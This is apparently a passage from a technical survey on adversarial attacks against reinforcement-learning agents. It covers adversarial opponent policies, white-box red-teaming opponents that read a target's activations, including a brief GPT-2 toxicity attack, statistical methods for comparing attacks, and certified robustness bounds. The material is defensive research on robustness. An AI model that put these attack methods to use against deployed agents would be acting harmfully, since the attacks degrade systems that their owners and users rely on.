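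In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the games, and an adversarial blocker won 86%. The runner's success rate dropped from 53% to 14%, a relative loss of 74%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. Training the adversary took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

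To check that the runner lost because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but only 22% against a normal blocker, which was worse than before. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the ordinary runner, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat it.

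The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an opponent that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This beat one target 88% of the time but two others only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. With four-legged robots, the target observed 15 numbers for the opponent's joints instead of 24, which fits the idea that an opponent has more power when it controls more of what the target sees.

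Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against its adversary. The adversary's success rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, tripping the runner.

### An opponent that reads the target's network

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the opponent access to the target's network. They used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. At every step, the opponent received the game state and one of four sets of extra information:

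- nothing, as in the work of Gleave and colleagues;
- the target's probabilities for its 19 possible actions, and its estimate of its own future reward;
- the activations of the last layer of the target's network before its outputs;
- all of these together.

The action probabilities show the opponent what the target is likely to do next. Because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, the opponent can reverse the sign of the target's reward estimate to get a first estimate of its own expected reward. The activations summarise the features of the game that the target has learned to detect.

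Casper and colleagues trained each kind of opponent for 50 million steps against 20 targets. All three white-box opponents learned faster than the black-box one and ended with a better score. The two that read the activations did best, scoring as well after 5 million steps as the black-box opponent did after 50 million. At ten steps per second, 5 million steps take about six days and 50 million take about 58. The white-box opponents' lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the one that read actions and reward estimates, and p ≤ 0.00002 for the other two).

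In a similar test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, attackers learned to alter the model's internal activations so that it produced toxic text. Attackers that could also read the activations learned faster and were ahead after 90,000 steps, but the two groups performed similarly after 150,000.

### Editing an observation and acting in the game

The weights are useful in different ways to an attacker that edits observations and to one that plays against the target. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation and $b$ an opponent's move. The probability of the next state is

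$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for an edit,}\qquad \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b)\quad\text{for a move.}$$

An edit to the target's observations changes its network's input directly, so an attacker with the weights can calculate the edit's effect, as PA-AD does. An opponent's move changes that input only through the game's next state. To use the target's gradient, the opponent would also have to know how its move changes that state, which depends on the game's physics. Casper and colleagues therefore gave the opponent extra observations from the target's network and trained it by trial and error.

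In the football experiment, unlimited training could in principle replace access to the target's network, as it could for attackers that edit observations. Both players see the same state $s$, and the target's activations $m(s)$ depend only on that state, so any white-box strategy $f(s,m(s))$ can be written as a function of $s$ alone. The white-box opponent's better final score probably means that 50 million steps were too few for the black-box opponent to match it. A target with memory is different because its activations may hold information about earlier play that the current state doesn't show.

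Faster learning still helps an opponent when practice is expensive or the target's owner limits it. Casper and colleagues point out that developers always have the weights of their own agents and attackers usually don't, so white-box opponents mainly help developers find flaws first. They also warn that outside auditors with only black-box access may miss weaknesses. Better training can make up for some of the missing access. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an opponent without access to the target's network. Its method redesigns the opponent's reward during training and looks for the moments when a mistake would do the target the most harm.

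### No clear benefit for robust training

If white-box opponents find weaknesses faster, training against them might produce more robust agents. Casper and colleagues tested this on the simulated robot HalfCheetah by training some agents alone, some against three black-box adversaries, and some against three white-box adversaries that had access to the agent's actions and activations. The adversaries disturbed the agent's motor forces instead of its observations. The researchers trained 50 agents of each kind for 2.5 million steps, kept the best 25, and tested them without an adversary under 64 combinations of friction and body mass.

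Agents trained against white-box adversaries coped better with the changed physics than agents trained alone (p = 0.036), but no better than agents trained against black-box adversaries. The task may have been simple enough for the black-box adversaries to find the important weaknesses too. The test also measured only resistance to unfamiliar physics, so any added resistance to new attackers may not have shown up.

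### Opponents written from recovered code

The benchmark *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) compares levels of access for opponents when the target is a computer program instead of a neural network. It has large language models reconstruct 75 game-playing programs from their behaviour in five games, including poker and a StarCraft-like battle of robots. The models can watch the target play, and can also write opponents designed to force it into revealing situations. Writing opponents is a restricted kind of query, since the model can choose how to play against the target but not which state to show it.

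The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the initial distance between their programs' actions and the target's. Letting the models write test opponents improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 model-game pairs, though mostly for the stronger models. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average error fell from 0.26 to 0.20, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.15.

Rahmani and colleagues then gave the models no code, the recovered code, or the target's real code, and had them write opponents. Recovered code measurably helped, especially for weaker models that otherwise struggled to find an effective counter-strategy. An opponent can thus gain some of the benefit of reading the target's program by first watching and testing the target.

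## How to measure and compare the loss of reward

An access gap measures the value of access to the agent's model only if the two attacks are otherwise identical. Even then, the size of the gap depends on the budget, and a few runs may not be enough to measure it.

### Changing one thing at a time

He and colleagues tested nine attacks in a way that separates the effect of access to the agent's model from the effect of the attack method. The table shows two of these attacks against the A3C agent in Breakout. Without an attack, the agent scored 384.52.

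| | With access | Without access | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.45 | 120.42 | 84.97 |
| AAT | 8.21 | 20.36 | 12.15 |
| FGSM minus AAT | 27.24 | 100.06 | |

Access to the network helped both FGSM and AAT, but it helped FGSM seven times as much. The access gap therefore depends on the method, and a study should report one for each. Comparing FGSM with access against AAT without access gives a gap of −15.09, which could wrongly suggest that access is a disadvantage.

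Both attackers must also use the same norm and budget and change the same part of the input. Zhao and colleagues let their attacker change only the newest frame, because the earlier ones are already in the agent's memory. Other attackers change all four frames in the stack, so the same L2 budget, spread evenly, changes each value half as much.

Some budgets cover the whole episode instead of a single step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the combined size of all perturbations in an episode. With an L2 limit, an attacker that perturbs 1,000 steps equally can use only about 3% of the budget at each step.

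The measured loss also depends on when the attack starts. In Cartpole, Zhao and colleagues' attacker has to record 50 steps before it can make its first prediction. The agent keeps the reward it earns during those steps, so even a perfect attack couldn't bring its score to zero. A white-box attack that began at the first step would seem stronger even if its perturbations were no better.

### Curves instead of single budgets

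At a very small budget no attack works, and at a very large one every attack drives the agent to the lowest possible score. The access gap is close to zero in both cases. Suppose a Pong agent that normally scores 21 has the following returns under attack:

| Budget | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 15 | 3 | −14 | −21 | −21 |
| Without access | 20 | 15 | 3 | −14 | −21 |
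| Access gap | 5 | 12 | 17 | 7 | 0 |

Testing only the largest budget would suggest that secrecy gives no protection, while testing only 0.002 would show a gap of 17 points. Plotting the return against the budget shows how the gap changes. The curves also show how much budget each attacker needs to do the same harm. In this example, the attacker without access always needs twice as much. Unlike the gap in points, this ratio doesn't shrink as the agent approaches the minimum score. The linear approximation behind FGSM predicts a constant ratio, although real curves may not have one.

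Comparing two attacks reveals little when both leave the agent with almost no reward, as in Huang and colleagues' results on the robot task Hopper Stand. The robot's average return was 1.85 under white-box PGD and 1.25 under SEBA, with standard deviations of 5.56 and 3.75, about three times the averages. Ten scores have a standard deviation three times their average when nine are zero and one is not. The difference between the attacks therefore probably comes from a single run under each, scoring about 18.5 under PGD and about 12.5 under SEBA.

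Researchers have to choose the range of budgets separately for each game, since a perturbation that ruins a Pong agent may hardly affect a Space Invaders agent. If the attacker is learned, they should also train a new one for each budget.

### What ten runs can show

The standard error of the average of $n$ independent runs is $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is their standard deviation. In the Breakout tests by He and colleagues, many of the returns under perturbations made without access to the agent's model had a standard deviation of about 8 over ten runs, which gives a standard error of $8/\sqrt{10}\approx2.5$. The 95% confidence interval extends about 5.7 points either side of the average, using Student's t-distribution to allow for the small number of runs.

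These scores are precise enough for some comparisons but not for others. For the DQN agent, the access gap for FGSM was 84 points, give or take about 6. The gap for AdvRL-GAN was 8 points, give or take about 7, so it could be almost zero. When the attacker had no access to the model, the agent scored 56.9 under EDGE and 53.5 under PIA, a difference that could easily be chance.

All of these intervals describe one trained agent. Running it 1,000 times would reduce the standard error to 0.25, but wouldn't show how much reward another DQN agent, trained from different starting weights, would lose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote and lists many reasons why training runs differ, including the starting weights, the agent's exploration and even small inconsistencies in GPU calculations.

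For $K$ trained targets and $n$ episodes with each, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Kn}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between targets and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between episodes with the same target. Suppose these are 15 and 8. Ten episodes with one target give a standard error of 15.2, whereas one episode with each of ten targets gives 5.4. Extra episodes reduce only the second term.

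The seeds used to train the surrogate and the attacker also add terms of the same kind. A study with only one surrogate can't show whether a transfer attack failed because keeping the model secret protects the target or because that surrogate happened to be a poor match.

Researchers can reduce the variation between episodes by giving both attackers the same starting states and averaging the difference in reward across the paired episodes. However, fixing all the random seeds is no substitute for more runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that the result may not hold with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may favour one algorithm.

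Large tables also produce false positives. Nine attacks on four agents in six games give 216 access gaps, and about 11 of them would appear significant at the 5% level even if access made no difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap would need a p-value below 0.023% to count as significant.

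### Averaging over games

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see how often a typical study's results would be misleading. When they summarised performance by the median score across games, they needed 50 to 100 runs per game to make the uncertainty acceptable, while most studies had used three or five.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends summarising scores with the interquartile mean. It pools the normalised scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme games can't dominate the interquartile mean, as they can an ordinary mean, and it varies less between samples than the median does.

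To find a confidence interval, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has for that game, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the runs drawn from all the games.
3. Repeat these two steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

These intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two attacks are equally strong. To estimate an access gap, the researcher should calculate the difference between the two conditions in each repetition, then compute an interval for those differences.

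Later guidance broadly agrees. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals as the default but notes that they generally need more data to be narrow. It suggests checking whether the results fit the assumptions of a more powerful method, such as Student's t.

The interquartile mean can hide the worst failures, which is a serious drawback in research on attacks. Suppose an attack has no effect in 16 of 20 runs and removes all of the agent's reward in the other four. The mean loss is 20%, but the interquartile mean is zero because all four failures fall in the worst quarter of runs, which it discards. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each value. A profile would show that a fifth of the runs earned no reward.

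### Reporting the harshest attack

The strongest attack on one agent may be weak against another. In the Pong tests by He and colleagues, when the attacker had access to the agent's model, PA-AD did the most harm to the DQN agent, AAT to A3C, FGSM to TRPO and AdvRL-GAN to PPO. PA-AD reduced the DQN agent's score to −21 but the TRPO agent's only to −9.98. Testing PA-AD alone would make the TRPO agent seem much more robust than the DQN agent, but FGSM reduced the TRPO agent's score to −20.48.

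The fairest single figure for an agent is its lowest return under any of the attacks tested. Comparisons between attackers with and without access to the model should also use the lowest return in each case. An attacker with the weights can also run every black-box method, so the lowest return with access should take the results of those methods into account.

For the DQN agent in Pong, the lowest return was −21 with access and −18.34 without it, a gap of 2.7 points. FGSM alone would give a gap of 38.7, which reflects how much that attack depends on the weights. The 2.7-point gap is a better guide to how much protection secrecy gave this agent. However, the agent was too close to the minimum score for a large gap to be possible, so smaller budgets might show a greater benefit from secrecy.

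When researchers test many attackers and report the lowest average reward, as with the learned attackers of 2021, the result is partly luck unless they measure that attacker again on new episodes. If 100 attackers are equally strong and each average has a standard error of 2.5 points, the lowest average will typically be about 6 points below the true value.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar bias in research on training. The algorithm CURL had seemed better than DER partly because CURL's developers reported maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

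### Certified lower bounds

The lowest return under any tested attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. A certified lower bound is a return below which no permitted perturbation can push the agent. Like the certificates for single actions, it holds for every attacker within the budget, regardless of the attacker's access to the model.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed several such bounds for agents that choose actions by their Q-values. The budget is an L2 limit $\epsilon$ at each step. One method first makes the agent act on its observation plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the attacker can then shift the complete list of noise values by at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$. If this shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the attacked episodes can't differ much from episodes with noise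 alone. Wu and colleagues proved that the $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile under noise alone, where

$$p'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, with 100 steps, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the shift is one standard deviation, and $p=50\%$ gives $p'=16\%$. If the 16th percentile under noise is 12 points, the median return under attack is at least 12.

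In practice, researchers estimate this percentile from a limited number of noisy episodes. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) proves a version of the bound that accounts for the sampling error and holds at a chosen confidence level.

Wu and colleagues also give a bound on the average return, which is much looser. It subtracts

$$(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}$$

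from the average under noise. In the same example, if scores run from −21 to 21, this is 33.5 points. Even an agent that won every point under noise would have a guaranteed average of only −12.5.

These two formulas treat the perturbations as a fixed list, but a real attacker can react to what happens during the episode. According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 method by Kumar and colleagues covers such attackers. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same mathematical result to find the lowest possible probability that the return exceeds each value, then combines these probabilities into a lower bound on the average return.

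A third method from *CROP* examines each decision separately. The agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If these averages, $\tilde Q$, lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, no perturbation smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

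can make the agent switch from its preferred action $a_1$ to action $a$. Suppose a Pong agent has smoothed Q-values of 0.6 for "down", 0.2 for "stay" and −0.5 for "up", on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\sigma=0.03$. It takes a perturbation of at least 0.009 to make the agent stay and at least 0.023 to make it move up.

For a given budget, a search program follows every action that a perturbation could cause at each step. The lowest return on any branch is the certified bound. The bound also holds against attackers that react to events, because the search includes every action they could cause. The method works only in deterministic environments, and the number of branches can grow very quickly. The Q-value averages come from random samples, so each radius holds only with high probability.

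Wu and colleagues compared these bounds with the returns of the same agents under PGD in Pong and Freeway. With the branching search, the bound equaled the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so no other attack at those budgets could have lowered the return further. For Freeway agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' 2020 penalty, the bounds stayed close to the PGD results even at large budgets.

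When the return under attack is higher than the certified lower bound, the worst-case return lies between them. Suppose PGD leaves an agent with 24 points and the certificate guarantees 15. Either a stronger attack exists or the bound is loose, and we can't tell which from these numbers alone. Wu and colleagues found agents with the same return under attack but very different certificates.

A certificate also gives an upper bound on the access gap. If the best black-box attack on this agent leaves it with a reward of 26 points, an attacker who can read the weights could lower that by at most another 11.

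The guarantees apply only to the smoothed agent, so the attacks in the comparison must target that agent too. More noise makes the Q-values change less with the observation, but it also brings them closer together and can make the agent play worse. Wu and colleagues found noise levels of 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for most Pong agents, and with the branching search they could certify a useful return for these agents only at small budgets. AAT's L2 budget of 1.5 is at least 50 times these noise levels, so the certificates don't bound the harm AAT could do.

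Newer methods cover more kinds of budget and more measures of performance. Li and colleagues describe ReCePS, a 2024 method that also handles L1 budgets and limits on the number of values an attacker may change. They extend it to a risk-averse score, which penalises returns that vary a lot between episodes:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\approx\mathbb E[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X],\qquad\beta<0,$$

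where $X$ is the return. With $\beta=-0.1$, an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, the score is about 16.8. In their experiments, training agents to be risk-averse generally raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets, but too much risk aversion made the agents overly cautious and lowered the bounds again.

### What a study should report

The table below lists the details needed to compare two attacks and gives them for SEBA and for AAT without access. "Ten runs" can mean ten trained targets, ten trained attackers or ten sets of episodes with the same networks, so a study should report the number of targets, attackers and sets of episodes separately.

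| Detail | SEBA on simulated robots | AAT without access on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries, environment and rewards | Environment and rewards; the target's actions during the attack |
| Environment steps | 160,000 | 40,000 recorded episodes; number of steps not given |
| Target queries in training | 800,000 | 0 |
| Target queries per attacked step | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate's relation to the target | No surrogate policy | Different training algorithm and network |
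| Norm and budget | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.5 |
| Input changed | The whole image, at every step | All four frames, at every step |
| Runs | 10 random seeds | 10 evaluation runs |
| Noise baseline | None in the main results | None in the main results |
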